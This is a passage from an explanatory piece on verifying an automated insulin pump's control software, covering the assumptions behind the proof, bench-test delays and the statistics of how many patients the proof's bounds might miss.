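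| The device runs the verified controller on time | Software checks, and tests of the real hardware with a simulated patient | Different weights, or an unmodelled delay |
| If a bound fails, the device or the user responds in time | Fault tests, and trials of how users react | An undetected fault, or a user who takes too long |
| The whole system is safe and useful in practice | Clinical trials, and monitoring after release | Harm that the earlier analysis did not predict |

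In hardware tests with a simulated patient, the equipment that links the real pump and sensor to the computer can add its own delays. The FDA recommends measuring these delays and allowing for them. Otherwise, the control loop tested on the bench differs from the one in the proof.

The proof is most valuable for rare events. Using testing alone, a trial would need about 300,000 patient-days without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures occur on fewer than one patient-day in 100,000. That is about 820 patients for a year, even if every day counts as an independent test. Few trials are that large, and a software update could make the result obsolete. A proof covers rare combinations of states and disturbances within its bounds, and a verifier can repeat it after each update.

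But the bounds assumed in the proof rest on statistics. Suppose the manufacturer measures insulin sensitivity in 300 randomly chosen patients and finds all of them within the assumed range. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of the intended population lies outside it. If 100,000 people use the device, the proof could fail to cover as many as 1,000 of them. Their safety depends on the dose limits, the fallback mode and how quickly the device detects that they are outside the range.
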